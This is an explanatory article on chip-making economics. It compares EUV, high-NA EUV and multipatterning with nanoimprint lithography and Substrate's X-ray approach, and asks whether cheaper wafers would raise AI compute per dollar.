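# Could nanoimprint lithography and other new chip-making methods lower the cost of AI compute?

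## How chips are made and where the money goes

Lithography is the step in chip manufacturing that forms a circuit pattern in a thin film on a disc of silicon. For advanced chips, factories do this with machines that project light. The most capable machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of one at $225 million. Several companies want to form the patterns in other ways. Nanoimprint lithography presses a relief template into the film, and other methods use X-rays or particle beams. Their backers expect much cheaper chips. AI systems run on very large numbers of advanced chips, so a cheaper way to make them might raise compute per dollar, the amount of computing performance a dollar buys. The size of the gain depends on how factories make chips and on the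 other costs of getting a chip into use.

### One layer at a time

Chips are made on wafers, which are polished slices of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. The factory makes many chips side by side on each wafer and saws them apart at the end into pieces called dies. A wafer can hold anywhere from a few dozen to thousands of dies, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023). It holds only a few dozen of the large logic dies that do the calculating in AI systems.

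The factory builds the circuits in layers, and each layer goes through much the same cycle, which ASML's *Strategic report* divides into seven steps. The factory deposits a thin film of conductor, insulator or semiconductor on the wafer. It coats that film with resist, a material that will take the pattern. The lithography machine then forms the pattern in the resist, which today's factories do by shining patterned light on it. In the more common kind of resist, light makes the exposed areas soluble, so baking and developing the wafer removes them and leaves a stencil. Reactive gases then etch the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. On some layers the factory also fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts. Finally, it strips off the remaining resist, leaving the pattern in the material underneath.

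Lithography is one of the seven steps. A cheaper lithography method lowers the cost of the other six only if it also reduces the number of times the wafer must repeat the steps.

Factories inspect wafers between steps. Optical instruments bounce light off the wafer and are fast enough to use in the production line. Electron beams can pick out details of about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) but are slower, so factories mostly use them after etching. This detail matters because, according to ASML, a flaw a couple of nanometres wide can make a whole chip useless.

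The cycle then repeats for each layer, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. The whole process takes months, though the company's accounts differ on how many (more than three in one, up to four in another, up to six in a third). Factories reserve EUV for the critical layers, which have the finest features, and print most of the others with deep ultraviolet light (DUV), an older and cheaper technology.

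### Why finer lines cost more

Today's lithography machines are projectors. They shine light through a mask, or bounce it off one, and the mask carries the chip pattern at a larger scale, commonly four times the printed size. Optics shrink the image onto the resist, then the machine moves the wafer and prints the next copy. A standard EUV machine can print an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at once, or 858 square millimetres, according to ASML's specification. This limits the size of an ordinary die, and the largest processors come close to the limit.

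How fine a line the projector can print follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / NA

Resolution here is the width of the smallest feature. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus, so larger optics have a larger NA. The factor k1 stands for everything else, including the resist, the shape of the illumination and the corrections that engineers build into the mask. Engineers can lower k1, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

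Take a standard EUV machine. Its light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm and its NA is 0.33. ASML quotes a resolution of 13 nm, which implies a k1 of about 0.32:

0.32 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 13 nm

Even at the k1 limit of 0.25, the same machine could not get below about 10 nm. The best DUV machines have a much larger NA, 1.35, which they reach by projecting through a layer of water, but their 193 nm wavelength limits them to roughly 36 nm at the same k1.

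There are two ways to print finer lines with a single exposure, and both are expensive. Shorter wavelengths need new light sources, resists and optics. Most materials, including lenses, absorb EUV light, so EUV machines steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. Each mirror absorbs around 40% of the light that reaches it, an engineer at the design-software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering. After six mirrors, less than 5% of the light is left.

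The other way is to enlarge the optics. ASML's high-NA EUV machines raise the NA from 0.33 to 0.55, which improves the resolution to 8 nm, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* specification. Each machine costs close to $380 million, and the new optics halve the area of each exposure to 429 square millimetres, according to More Than Moore's *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (2026). A die of the full standard size therefore needs two exposures that meet exactly in the middle. Intel already uses high-NA machines for a few layers of some laptop processors.

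Factories can also get below the resolution limit without a new machine, by multipatterning. They build one fine layer out of several coarser patterning steps. The need is already there. Patel and colleagues put the limit of a single standard EUV exposure at a pitch of about 28 nm, pitch being the width of one line plus the gap beside it. The finest wiring at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips under contract for others, has a pitch of 23 nm. (Names such as "2 nm" for a manufacturing process are labels; nothing on the chip has to measure 2 nm.)

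The simplest version of multipatterning splits the shapes of one layer between two masks. The factory prints and etches the first set, coats the wafer with fresh resist, then prints and etches the second set in the gaps. In another version, the factory prints lines far enough apart for a single exposure, coats their sides with a thin film and etches away the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one. More exposures then cut the walls to length. Either way, the layer needs more masks, more time on the machine and more rounds of deposition and etching. Each EUV mask blank costs about $100,000 before it is patterned.

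The later passes must also align precisely with the first. If they don't, lines break, or lines that should be separate touch (Hogan, 2025, *Turning another EUVL resolution knob*).

Intel has reported replacing three standard EUV exposures on one metal layer, and more than 40 process steps in all, with a single high-NA exposure and far fewer steps. *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share* (Patel and Koch, 2025) sets this example beside cost figures from IBM, which found that a high-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a standard one. A four-mask version of the older process costs 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as the single high-NA pass, so high-NA is cheaper in that case. It probably isn't cheaper where two standard exposures would do the job. Cutting steps lowers the cost of a layer only if the machine that makes this possible is cheap enough, and makers of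 new lithography tools hope to offer such a machine.

### Overlay, throughput and yield

A lithography method is useful in a factory only if it prints fine lines, puts each layer in the right place, works fast and leaves very few flaws.

Overlay is the error in placing one layer on top of another, measured in nanometres. Van den Hurk (2021) writes in *Aligning lithography to the nanometer* that a wafer enters the machine positioned to within about 80 micrometres, roughly the width of a hair. Sensors then use alignment marks on the wafer to find its position to fractions of a nanometre. As a rule of thumb, Patel and colleagues allow an overlay error of a tenth of the feature size, or about 1.2 nm for a 12 nm line. They put the overlay error between two of ASML's latest EUV machines at around 0.9 nm.

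Throughput is the number of wafers one tool processes in an hour. A tool costs nearly the same whether it runs fast or slowly, so doubling its throughput halves the purchase price per wafer. ASML gives 220 wafers an hour for its current standard EUV machine (its chief executive says 230 in the same document) and 175 for the high-NA one. These figures hold only for a stated dose, the amount of light each patch of resist receives. The smallest features tend to need a higher dose, so the machine has to spend longer on each patch.

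That leaves flaws. Defect density, D, is the number of chip-killing flaws per square centimetre, and yield, Y, is the share of dies that work. The simplest formula connecting them uses the area of the die, A:

Y = exp(−A × D)

The area of a die multiplied by the density of flaws gives the average number of fatal flaws per die. The exponential turns that average into the chance that a die has none. The formula assumes that flaws are points, that each one is fatal and that they fall at random, according to the lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

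The formula is so important for AI chips because it multiplies area by defect density. *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment* (2025) uses a defect density of 0.09 per square centimetre for a 7 nm process, which is a few generations old. The table shows the formula's results at that density, at twice that density and at ten times that density, for a small die and for one about as large as the biggest processors.

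| Killing flaws per cm² | Yield of a 100 mm² die | Yield of an 800 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 91% | 49% |
| 0.18 | 84% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 41% | under 0.1% |

A process in the bottom row could still make small chips, at a painful cost. It could make practically no large ones.

The same arithmetic shows why large dies are expensive even when manufacturing goes well. By the dies-per-wafer formula in *SIAM* (2021), a 300 mm wafer holds about 640 dies of 100 square millimetres or about 64 dies of 800 square millimetres. At 0.09 defects per square centimetre, about 585 of the small dies and 31 of the large ones work. A large die has eight times the area of a small one, but each working large die accounts for more than 18 times as much of the wafer's cost.

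Under these assumptions, the defect densities of the separate layers add up. If 100 layers contribute equally to a total of 0.09 defects per square centimetre, each can add only 0.0009, which is less than one killing flaw per layer on an entire wafer. A new method that takes over even a few layers has to be about that clean, or fewer chips will work.

Real factories get slightly higher yields than the simple formula predicts, because flaws tend to cluster and a second flaw on an unusable die does no further harm. Cost models therefore often use Y = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α), where a smaller α means tighter clustering. With the α of 10 that goes with the 7 nm figure, the yield of the large die rises only from 49% to 50%; with an α of 2 it would be 54%. Spare cores (repeated calculating units) help more, because designers can add extra ones to a die and switch off any that are broken. *Lifecycle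 Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) includes this practice in its estimates. The simple formula is best read as the share of flawless dies, and a chip seller can often sell some of the others.

### From sand to a data centre

A finished wafer is still a long way from a working AI system. The costs pile up roughly in this order:

1. The wafer. Its cost to the factory covers machines, masks, materials, energy and staff. The factory's customer pays the wafer price, which includes the factory owner's profit.
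2. The die. Each working die carries its share of the wafer price, plus the share of the dies that failed. It also carries part of the cost of designing the chip.
3. Memory. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic die. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make it.
4. Advanced packaging, which joins the logic dies and the HBM into one unit.
5. The chip seller's margin. Nvidia, for example, designs and sells chips that TSMC manufactures, and sets its own price.
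6. The server that holds the chips, with its boards, ordinary processors and cooling.
7. The network that links thousands of servers.
8. The building, with its electrical and cooling equipment.
9. Power, for as long as the chips run.

Yield also matters at the packaging stage. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) calculates the overall yield of a single chip by multiplying the yields of wafer, die, packaging and test. Packages with several dies are more complicated, and a failure can cost more because one bad joint can mean scrapping a good logic die and the memory beside it.

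A saving on an item at the top of the list lowers the total bill by a smaller percentage. If the item makes up a fraction s of the total and its price falls by a fraction c, the total falls by a fraction s × c. The price may also fall by less than the full saving, because a factory owner with cheaper wafers can keep the wafer price unchanged, and a chip seller with cheaper dies can do the same with the chip price. Any "compute per dollar" figure should therefore be labelled with what it covers, because a figure for the chip alone can look much better than one for the whole data centre.

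Forecasters of AI progress care about the cost of compute because the amount the world buys in a year equals spending multiplied by compute per dollar. AI companies have been raising their spending very quickly, but they can't do so forever. Spending that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in ten years, and long before then it would run into the limits of revenue, credit and finally the economy. Once spending growth slows, further growth in compute has to come mostly from cheaper compute, and cheaper chip-making is an obvious place to look for it.

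Opinions differ widely on how much new chip-making methods could save. Supporters of nanoimprint say that pressing a pattern onto a wafer requires a far simpler machine than projecting one. Substrate, an American start-up, says its X-ray tool can print each layer in a single exposure and halve the cost of a leading-edge wafer. Another start-up, xLight, wants to supply existing EUV machines with light from a particle accelerator. ASML says better versions of the machines factories already own will keep lowering costs. Sceptics say the wafer accounts for too little of the cost of AI compute for any of these changes to matter much. Others think cost is the wrong thing to look at, since demand for advanced chips already exceeds what the world's factories can make.

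## The case for pressing patterns instead of projecting them

A nanoimprint lithography tool presses a quartz template that carries the circuit pattern in relief into liquid resist on the wafer. It then hardens the resist and lifts the template away. Since the tool projects no image, the Rayleigh criterion does not apply, and the width of the finest line depends on how finely the template maker can carve the quartz. Supporters conclude that a factory could print lines as fine as EUV's with a much cheaper machine, and that on some layers one imprint could replace several patterning steps.

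### From heated plastic to liquid resist

The engineer Stephen Chou introduced nanoimprint in 1995. He heated a plastic film until it softened, pressed a hard mould into it, let it cool and pulled the mould away. *Nanoimprint Lithography* (Koch and Patel, 2025) traces the invention to the University of Minnesota, where Chou was working at the time, while HK01's *中國首台納米壓印光刻機投入產線 繞開DUV的納米壓印能走多遠？* places it at Princeton University, where he later made his career.

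Heat makes this version a poor fit for chips with many layers. Silicon expands as it warms, and a 33 mm strip lengthens by about 85 nm per degree Celsius, while factories have to align critical layers to within a nanometre or two.

In 1999 Grant Willson, a chemist at the University of Texas at Austin, introduced a version of nanoimprint that needs no heat, according to *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography* (Resnick, 2026). The tool presses a transparent template into a runny liquid, then shines ultraviolet light through the template to harden the liquid. Resnick, who works for Canon's nanoimprint subsidiary, says the tool works at room temperature and presses with less than a twentieth of an atmosphere.

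The start-up Molecular Imprints began commercializing the university's liquid method in 2001, and Canon bought the company in 2014. Canon is best known for cameras and printers, but it also makes lithography machines, mostly of older types. It had been studying imprinting since 2004 and developing a production machine since 2009 (Canon, 2015). It supplied its FPA-1200NZ2C machine to a Toshiba memory factory in 2017 (Canon, 2017), and put a machine of the same name on general sale in October 2023.

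### One imprint, step by step

Canon's machine works on one field at a time, up to 26 by 33 mm, the same maximum as for a standard EUV exposure. Most of the timings below come from Koch and Patel, who describe the cycle in detail.

An ink-jet printer inside the machine first puts drops of resist on the field in a single pass, which takes about a third of a second. A projection machine needs an even coat of resist, but an imprint machine has to fill hollows in the template, so the printer puts more resist where there is more volume to fill. If it puts down too little, some features come out incomplete.

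The machine then lowers the template. Gas pressure behind the plate makes its centre bulge by about 10 micrometres, so the centre touches the liquid first. As the machine releases the pressure, the plate flattens and the contact spreads outwards, pushing excess resist towards the edges. The liquid flows quickly into the relief, as Ifuku, Yonekawa and colleagues (2024) describe. Capillary action, the effect that draws water up a narrow tube, pulls the liquid in, so the machine can press gently. It waits a fraction of a second for the last gaps to fill, because an air bubble would leave a hole in the pattern.

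While the resist is still liquid, the machine can slide the template sideways to line it up with the layers below. Microscopes look through the template at alignment marks on it and on the wafer. The marks are fine gratings with slightly different spacings. Where they overlap, they produce broad stripes called moiré fringes, which move a long way when one grating shifts slightly. This lets the machine measure alignment errors much smaller than the microscopes could resolve directly.

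Sixteen "fingers", each with its own actuator, hold the template and can shift it or slightly change its shape. To correct more complicated distortions, an array of tiny mirrors steers laser light onto selected spots of the template, which expand as they warm. Canon's *FPA-1200NZ2C* product page lists an overlay error of 4 nm or less, which is too much for the most demanding layers of a processor.

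A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resist. The machine lifts the template in less than a tenth of a second. A release coating on the template and an adhesion layer on the wafer help the resist stay on the wafer. The wafer then moves, and the cycle repeats on the next field.

The whole cycle takes about 1.3 seconds. A 300 mm wafer has roughly 100 fields, so with time for loading and measurement, one imprint station processes about 25 wafers an hour. Canon sells the stations in sets of four to reach 100 wafers an hour.

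The template never quite touches the wafer, so a thin film of hardened resist, called the residual layer, remains at the bottom of every hollow in the pattern. The factory has to clear this layer with a short plasma etch before it can etch the material underneath. In ordinary lithography, the developer washes the unwanted resist away completely.

That etch also removes some of the resist that forms the pattern. If the residual layer is thicker in one place than in another, an etch long enough to clear the thick part will narrow the lines near the thin part. The layer therefore has to be thin and even, which manufacturers achieve mainly by matching the drops to the pattern. Bumps on the wafer make this harder, and Resnick lists the consequences as uneven line widths, slower filling and lower yield.

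The factory has to add this etch, but it can skip the development step and the bake that follows an optical exposure. In *Nanoimprint lithography accelerating carbon neutrality in semiconductor production*, Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), the Japanese company that makes templates for Canon's system, counts the missing development step as a saving in cost and energy. Koch and Patel estimate that skipping the bake saves less than 1% of the total time and cost of processing a wafer, so any large saving has to come from elsewhere.

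### Making the template

The template has to carry the pattern at its final size. A projection mask is easier to draw because the optics shrink its image to a quarter of its size. According to Koch and Patel, even the most advanced optical masks have no features smaller than about 40 nm, while a template for critical layers would need features of about 20 nm.

Template makers begin with a master. An electron-beam writer draws the pattern in resist on a quartz plate, and etching then carves it into the quartz. Drawing the pattern is slow (a modern mask pattern takes at least eight hours), but drawing it at full size has some advantages.

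One advantage of imprinting is that the wafer ends up with the same pattern as the template. Light spreads as it passes through an optical mask, so engineers have to distort the shapes on the mask in advance to make them print correctly, which takes a lot of computing. Resnick points out that imprinting doesn't need this correction.

Imprinting can also reduce random errors. EUV light delivers few photons to each tiny patch of resist, and the number varies by chance, so some features come out misshapen. The problem gets much worse near the resolution limit. An imprint master has to be written only once, so its maker can use a slow resist that needs a large dose of electrons, which evens out the chance variation. Koch and Patel accept that, for these reasons, imprinting can in theory match or exceed EUV's resolution, though they don't expect it to replace EUV.

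A special imprint tool copies the master onto blank quartz plates, because wear or a stray particle would ruin hours of work if a factory pressed the master itself into thousands of wafers. Koch and Patel describe two generations of copies, in which the master produces "submasters" and these produce the working templates that go to the factory.

Canon's target for its copying tool is four replicas an hour, so a replica costs much less than a master. The copies are also very accurate. When Resnick measured three replicas from one master, feature positions differed between any two by no more than about 0.4 nm (three standard deviations). According to *Semi-OT*, a forum post that reproduces a magazine report on the machine, Canon says one replica can print 2,000 wafers, though chip makers who have tried the machine report a far shorter life.

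In December 2025 DNP announced a template with lines 10 nm wide. Canon's current machine prints lines as narrow as 14 nm, and Canon expects to reach 10 nm once templates improve (*Nanoimprint lithography semiconductor manufacturing system that covers diverse applications*, 2023). *Canon Prepares Nanoimprint Lithography Tool To Challenge EUV Scanners* (Shilov, 2023) equates the 14 nm figure with a wiring pitch of about 26 nm, close to what a standard EUV machine can print in one exposure. If the gaps on DNP's template are as wide as the lines, its pitch is 20 nm, which would be finer than the 23 nm pitch of TSMC's most closely spaced wiring.

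DNP reached 10 nm with double patterning (DNP, 2025). Its electron-beam writer drew lines at half the final density, and the film-and-etch method that chip factories use on wafers then turned each line into two. Factories pay for the extra deposition and etching on every wafer. Double patterning the master instead moves that expense to the template workshop, and each replica has the finer pattern. This is probably the most attractive feature of imprinting for very fine layers.

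DNP's published image, though, shows parallel lines and spaces, which are the easiest pattern to make this way. A processor's wiring also needs breaks in the lines at irregular positions, and making them requires further patterning on the template or the wafer.

DNP says the template could replace part of the EUV work for logic chips of the "1.4 nm generation" (a future manufacturing process) and help chip makers that have no EUV machines. It has begun evaluating the template and plans mass production in 2027. It is aiming for 4 billion yen in sales from its whole nanoimprint business in the 2030 financial year. At the exchange rate of the time, that was about $26 million, or roughly a ninth of the price of one EUV machine. Templates sell for much less than the machines that use them, but a target of that size does not suggest DNP expects a rapid takeover of advanced chip-making.

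### Where the savings would come from

The simplest part of the economic argument is the price of the machine. An EUV machine makes light by firing powerful lasers at droplets of molten tin, turning them into a glowing plasma. An imprint machine replaces the lasers, plasma and mirrors with a mercury lamp of a kind chip factories used in the 1970s. It still needs very accurate mechanics, but no projection optics.

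Canon told the Financial Times that its technology would be "one digit" cheaper than EUV, as Fortune (2024) reported. That presumably means a price with one digit fewer, or about a tenth. Koch and Patel arrive at the same fraction for a four-station machine. Since imprinting is slower, the saving per wafer is smaller. A machine with a tenth of the price and a throughput of 100 wafers an hour, against EUV's 220, costs about 22% as much per wafer:

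0.1 × 220 / 100 = 0.22

Koch and Patel round this to a quarter, a notable concession given that they think imprinting won't displace EUV. But the figure covers only the machine, not the templates or any chips lost to additional flaws.

The second source of savings is having fewer steps. Resnick and Iwasa (2018), in *Nanoimprint lithography and a perspective on cost of ownership*, argue that multipatterning raises costs and reduces accuracy, because each extra deposition, etch and exposure adds its own errors. A method that forms the finished pattern in one lithography step avoids both problems. They count EUV as one of these methods, so the argument for nanoimprint is strongest where the alternative is DUV, or where EUV itself needs more than one exposure.

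Canon's best-known cost estimate compares imprinting with DUV for making a dense array of contact holes 20 nm wide, the openings that factories fill with metal to connect one level of a chip to another. The best DUV machines cannot print such an array in a single exposure. Canon's Iwamoto, quoted in *Semi-OT*, estimates that an imprint system running at 80 wafers an hour would have a 43% lower cost of ownership, which includes the machine's price and running costs, than a DUV system for the same output.

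He also says the cost would "drop to 59 percent" with an improved system that processes 100 wafers an hour and gets 8,500 wafers out of each replica instead of 2,000. Read literally, this would make the improved system more expensive than the present one, which already costs only 57% as much as DUV, so he must mean a saving of 59%. HK01 mistakenly repeats both percentages as savings against EUV. Canon does not seem to have published a comparison with EUV in similar detail.

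Canon made these estimates about its own product and chose a case that suits it, since contact arrays are dense and repetitive and DUV handles them badly. The result also depends heavily on how long a template lasts, because the template's price is spread over the wafers it prints. A replica that lasted for 200 wafers instead of 2,000 would add ten times as much to the cost of each wafer.

Imprinting might also combine two patterning steps into one. Each level of a chip's wiring has horizontal wires and vertical connections, called vias, that lead down to the level below. Factories usually pattern the trenches for the wires and the holes for the vias separately, then fill both with copper, a process called dual damascene. A template with relief at two heights could shape the trenches and holes in a single imprint.

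DNP has already made sample templates for imprinting wires and vias together. This could save more than a cheaper machine alone, because the factory would also skip a round of resist, lithography and etching. The wires and vias would line up automatically, since both would come from the same template. Canon says only that forming complex patterns in one imprint "may reduce" the cost of ownership, and gives no figure. Yamakawa, Ifuku and colleagues (2024) report that Canon is applying imprinting to damascene wiring and to cut layers, which divide long lines into shorter pieces.

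Advocates also emphasize energy savings. DNP says imprinting needs about a tenth as much power in the exposure step as EUV or DUV immersion machines (which project patterns through water). It attributes this result to joint development in 2021 with Canon and the memory maker Kioxia. Canon claims the same saving over an EUV machine with a 250-watt light source. Both estimates come from companies that sell the technology, and neither includes power used in the rest of the factory.

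Imprint machines probably do use less power than EUV machines, but the difference is worth little money. Tom's Hardware's *New 1.4nm nanoimprint lithography template could reduce the need for EUV steps* says an EUV machine consumes 1,400 kW. At 220 wafers an hour, that is about 6.4 kWh per wafer for one exposure. Koch and Patel take Canon's claim to mean about 100 kW for an imprint machine, or 1 kWh per wafer at 100 wafers an hour. Imprinting would therefore save a little over 5 kWh per wafer for each layer, which is about 50 cents if electricity costs 10 cents per kWh. Lower consumption could still matter to a factory that can't get a bigger grid connection, or to a government with a carbon target.

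Imprinting would therefore save most on layers that now need several patterning steps, especially if one template can shape two levels together. A factory could imprint a few suitable layers and keep using EUV for others, because the etching and deposition that follow work the same way whichever machine formed the pattern. Tom's Hardware also describes imprinting as a complement to EUV and suggests contact layers and some multipatterning steps as realistic candidates.

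### Who is using it

Canon's first official sale of the commercial machine was to the Texas Institute for Electronics (van Gerven, 2024). The company shipped it on 26 September 2024. The institute is a consortium of chip companies, public bodies and research organisations, supported by the University of Texas at Austin. Its backers include Intel, Samsung and the American defence research agency DARPA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Canon delivers first nanoimprint lithography tool to US institute*. The institute uses the machine for research and prototypes (Canon, 2024). It specialises in joining different kinds of chip in one package, so the order is weak evidence of whether anyone will imprint advanced processors in volume.

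No large logic manufacturer has publicly followed. When DNP announced its 10 nm template, Tom's Hardware noted that no foundry (a factory that makes chips under contract) had committed to imprinting for high-volume production. Canon does not appear to have announced such a customer in 2026. Memory makers have gone further with trials. Bits&Chips (2025) reported that Canon wanted to sell 10 to 20 machines a year within two to four years.

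There are a few signs of continuing interest in nanoimprint. In a March 2026 talk, Resnick thanked Intel for some of the data, although these may concern a different use of the technology. *絶対王者ASMLの牙城を崩すキヤノン*, published in the Japanese business magazine FACTA in September 2026, still called nanoimprint the test of Canon's future growth. Resnick says the number of flaws will decide how factories use nanoimprint.

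Canon may make money from nanoimprint technology sooner by flattening wafers than by printing patterns. Canon (2026) announced a process that smooths wafers between layers and plans to sell equipment for it in 2027. An ink-jet printer puts drops of liquid on the wafer, with more in the low places, and the machine then presses a blank glass plate onto the whole surface and hardens the liquid. Because the plate is blank, it has no pattern to align and no delicate relief to break. The smoother surface helps any lithography method, including EUV.

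Canon plans to present the process at the SEMICON Japan trade fair in December 2026, according to HeadTopics' *キヤノン、ウエハー平坦化技術やArFドライ露光装置を紹介へ*. It also plans to present a new projection machine that uses 193 nm light, its first of that type in about 24 years. Canon is therefore investing in ordinary optical lithography as well as imprinting.

Imprinting is also attractive in China because export controls keep EUV machines and some DUV machines out of the country. Prinano, a Hangzhou company, delivered a step-by-step imprint machine to a Chinese customer in August 2025. In June 2026 it said that, with Shenzhen Litra Technology, it had validated the mass production of photonic chips on another model, the PL-AS, without DUV lithography. Prinano claims the approach cuts manufacturing costs to about a tenth of those of DUV-based production (Liu, 2026, *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech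 can produce optical chips without DUV*).

Photonic chips guide light and don't do general computing. They go into optical communication equipment, sensors and lidar, the laser ranging in some self-driving cars. Many of their structures are repeating patterns, such as gratings, which are well suited to stamping. HK01 adds that these chips usually have fewer than ten layers, and sometimes only three or four, so small alignment errors are less likely to build up. Prinano made its photonic chips on 8-inch wafers, which have less than half the area of the 300 mm wafers that advanced logic factories use.

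Prinano isn't trying to replace the production lines for advanced processors or AI accelerators, according to VnEconomy's *Startup Trung Quốc sản xuất chip quang tử*. The company also hasn't published the yield, defect density or production volume of its photonic wafers, so outsiders can't check the tenfold saving even for those.

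## The case for X-rays, accelerator light sources and particle beams

Another way to print finer lines, according to the Rayleigh criterion, is to shorten the wavelength again. Substrate, the start-up that promises to halve the cost of a leading-edge wafer, wants to do this with X-rays. xLight would start by supplying EUV machines with far more light at the wavelength they already use. Other companies write patterns directly onto the wafer with electron beams. Substrate makes by far the largest claims about cost but has published very little about how its machine works.

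### X-rays before Substrate

The idea of X-ray lithography is almost as old as the microchip. Gordon Moore mentioned X-rays in the 1965 article that introduced Moore's Law, as Hutcheson notes in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* (2025). According to Patel and colleagues, researchers at MIT made the first working devices with the technique in 1972, and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s.

Lenses don't work on X-rays, so these early systems could not shrink an image. They shone X-rays through a mask just above the wafer and printed the mask's shadow at full size. Mask makers therefore had to make features as small as those on the chip, as nanoimprint template makers do today. A bright, steady supply of X-rays usually required a very large particle accelerator.

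Chip makers could have worked on these problems, but they didn't need to because conventional light kept printing finer lines. Patel and colleagues say this is why the industry lost interest. Hutcheson adds that light at 13.5 nm eventually solved the problems that had held back the shorter X-rays. Physicists would call 13.5 nm light a soft X-ray. Gene Fuller of Texas Instruments coined "extreme ultraviolet" (EUV) as a marketing term to sell the idea to his managers. By Hutcheson's count, EUV took 29 years to displace DUV in leading factories.

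X-ray lithography made working chips but lost to a cheaper method. The cost comparison looks different now that the incumbent technology is so expensive. Scientists have also kept improving X-ray mirrors and compact sources for microscopy and spectroscopy.

### Substrate's machine

Substrate emerged from secrecy in October 2025 with about $100 million from investors and a valuation above $1 billion. It had a team of around 50, according to heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC*.

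According to the company's description, quoted in Converge Digest's *Substrate Raises US $100M to Reinvigorate U.S. Chip Production* (2025), radio waves accelerate pulses of electrons inside metal cavities. The electrons then fly past strong magnets of alternating polarity, which make them swerve from side to side and give off bursts of intense light. Mirrors direct the light to the wafer. X-rays reflect well only at very shallow angles, so the mirrors have to be extremely smooth and well aligned.

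Substrate hasn't disclosed the wavelength. Tom's Hardware, in *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators*, guesses that it uses soft X-rays of 1 to 10 nm. Accounts differ on the size of the equipment. According to heise online, the accelerator sits inside the lithography machine, but Patel and colleagues describe a light source on the scale of a factory. The difference affects the cost, since a factory-sized accelerator only makes sense if many machines share it.

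Substrate's description also does not mention a mask. Both heise online and Tom's Hardware raise the possibility that the beam might draw the pattern directly, which would be orders of magnitude too slow for mass production, according to Tom's Hardware.

The published evidence consists mainly of microscope images. One shows lines 12 nm wide with 13 nm between the ends of neighbouring lines. Another shows irregularly placed vias 12 nm across, the closest 30 nm apart centre to centre. Substrate also gave Patel and colleagues some performance figures. The table compares these results with ASML's standard EUV machines, using figures from Patel and colleagues and, for the line ends, Tom's Hardware.

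| Measure | Substrate | Standard EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Line pitch in one exposure | 36 nm (shown) | about 28 nm |
| Gap between line ends in one exposure | 13 nm (shown) | about 25 nm |
| Overlay | 1.6 nm or less (stated) | about 0.9 nm |
| Variation in feature width across a wafer | 0.25 nm (stated) | 0.7 nm |

The 12 nm lines are less impressive than they sound, because the gaps between them are 24 nm wide and a standard EUV machine could print lines that close together. Substrate may not have been trying for the smallest possible pitch, but coming generations of processors will need a pitch of 20 to 22 nm. The clean line ends are a better result, because factories now need extra masks to produce them. Patel and colleagues also rate the vias highly and put the images as a whole in the same class as high-NA EUV.

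An overlay error of 1.6 nm would be too large for the most critical layers, where a 12 nm feature allows about 1.2 nm. ASML's figure is for layers printed on two different machines, which are harder to align than layers printed on the same machine, and Substrate hasn't made clear which it measured. Substrate's figure for feature width is finer than factories can usually measure. Tom's Hardware thought the contacts in Substrate's own image were rather uneven in width.

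Outsiders have had little chance to check Substrate's claims. Reuters could not verify the images, according to Particle News' *Substrate Touts X-Ray Lithography Breakthrough After $100 Million Raise*. Patel and colleagues say their outside contacts consider the tool genuine. They also disclose that their firm has worked with Substrate since 2022, although the analysts who wrote the technical assessment had no access to confidential information.

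Fox Chapel Research, an analysis firm, likened Substrate to a fraud. Tom's Hardware's *Substrate's claims about revolutionary ASML-beating chipmaking technology scrutinized* summarizes the firm's complaints: the test patterns are elementary, the technical language is vague and the founders have no background in semiconductors. These are good reasons for doubt, but much the same could be true of a secretive start-up with a real machine.

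### What Substrate says a wafer will cost

Substrate says its machine can print every layer of an advanced chip in a single exposure, including the coarser layers that factories now print with DUV, which would make multipatterning unnecessary. Patel and colleagues give $40 million as the right order of magnitude for the machine's cost, and 莊, in *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影、技術成本僅High-NA EUV十分之一*, reports $50 million. Either figure is less than a seventh of the price of a high-NA EUV machine.

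Substrate plans to build its own factories in the United States and make chips for customers, as TSMC does, rather than sell its machine. It could then keep the whole saving, or pass it on, without persuading a cautious manufacturer to change its process. But it would also have to raise tens of billions of dollars and master all the other steps in making a chip. Hutcheson thinks Substrate has developed part of one process step among thousands.

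Substrate has made two different cost claims. One is that leading-edge wafers will cost 50% less than existing ones. James Proud, the founder, made a similar case to US Vice President JD Vance in March 2025, according to IO+'s *Substrate emerges from stealth to take on ASML and TSMC*. The other is that the cost of a wafer will fall from about $100,000 to roughly $10,000 by the end of the decade, as TrendForce (2025) relays from the Financial Times. *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC* (Van Gerven, 2025) gives the lower figure as below $10,000.

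The second version sounds like a tenfold cut, but $100,000 isn't today's cost. Substrate's statement compares its target with "the current cost-scaling path", and $100,000 is where the company thinks that path will lead by 2030. A 2 nm wafer now costs about $30,000, according to PhoneArena's *Major chipmaking breakthrough*. Measured against that, $10,000 would be a cut of about two thirds:

1 − 10,000 / 30,000 ≈ 67%

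The promised saving is therefore 50%, 67% or 90%, depending on the version and the baseline. It is also unclear whether $10,000 is the cost of making a wafer or the price charged for it. The $30,000 that customers pay today includes TSMC's profit, so a factory that sold wafers at cost would charge much less even with ordinary machines. Patel and colleagues' own model gives a saving of 25% on the most favourable assumptions.

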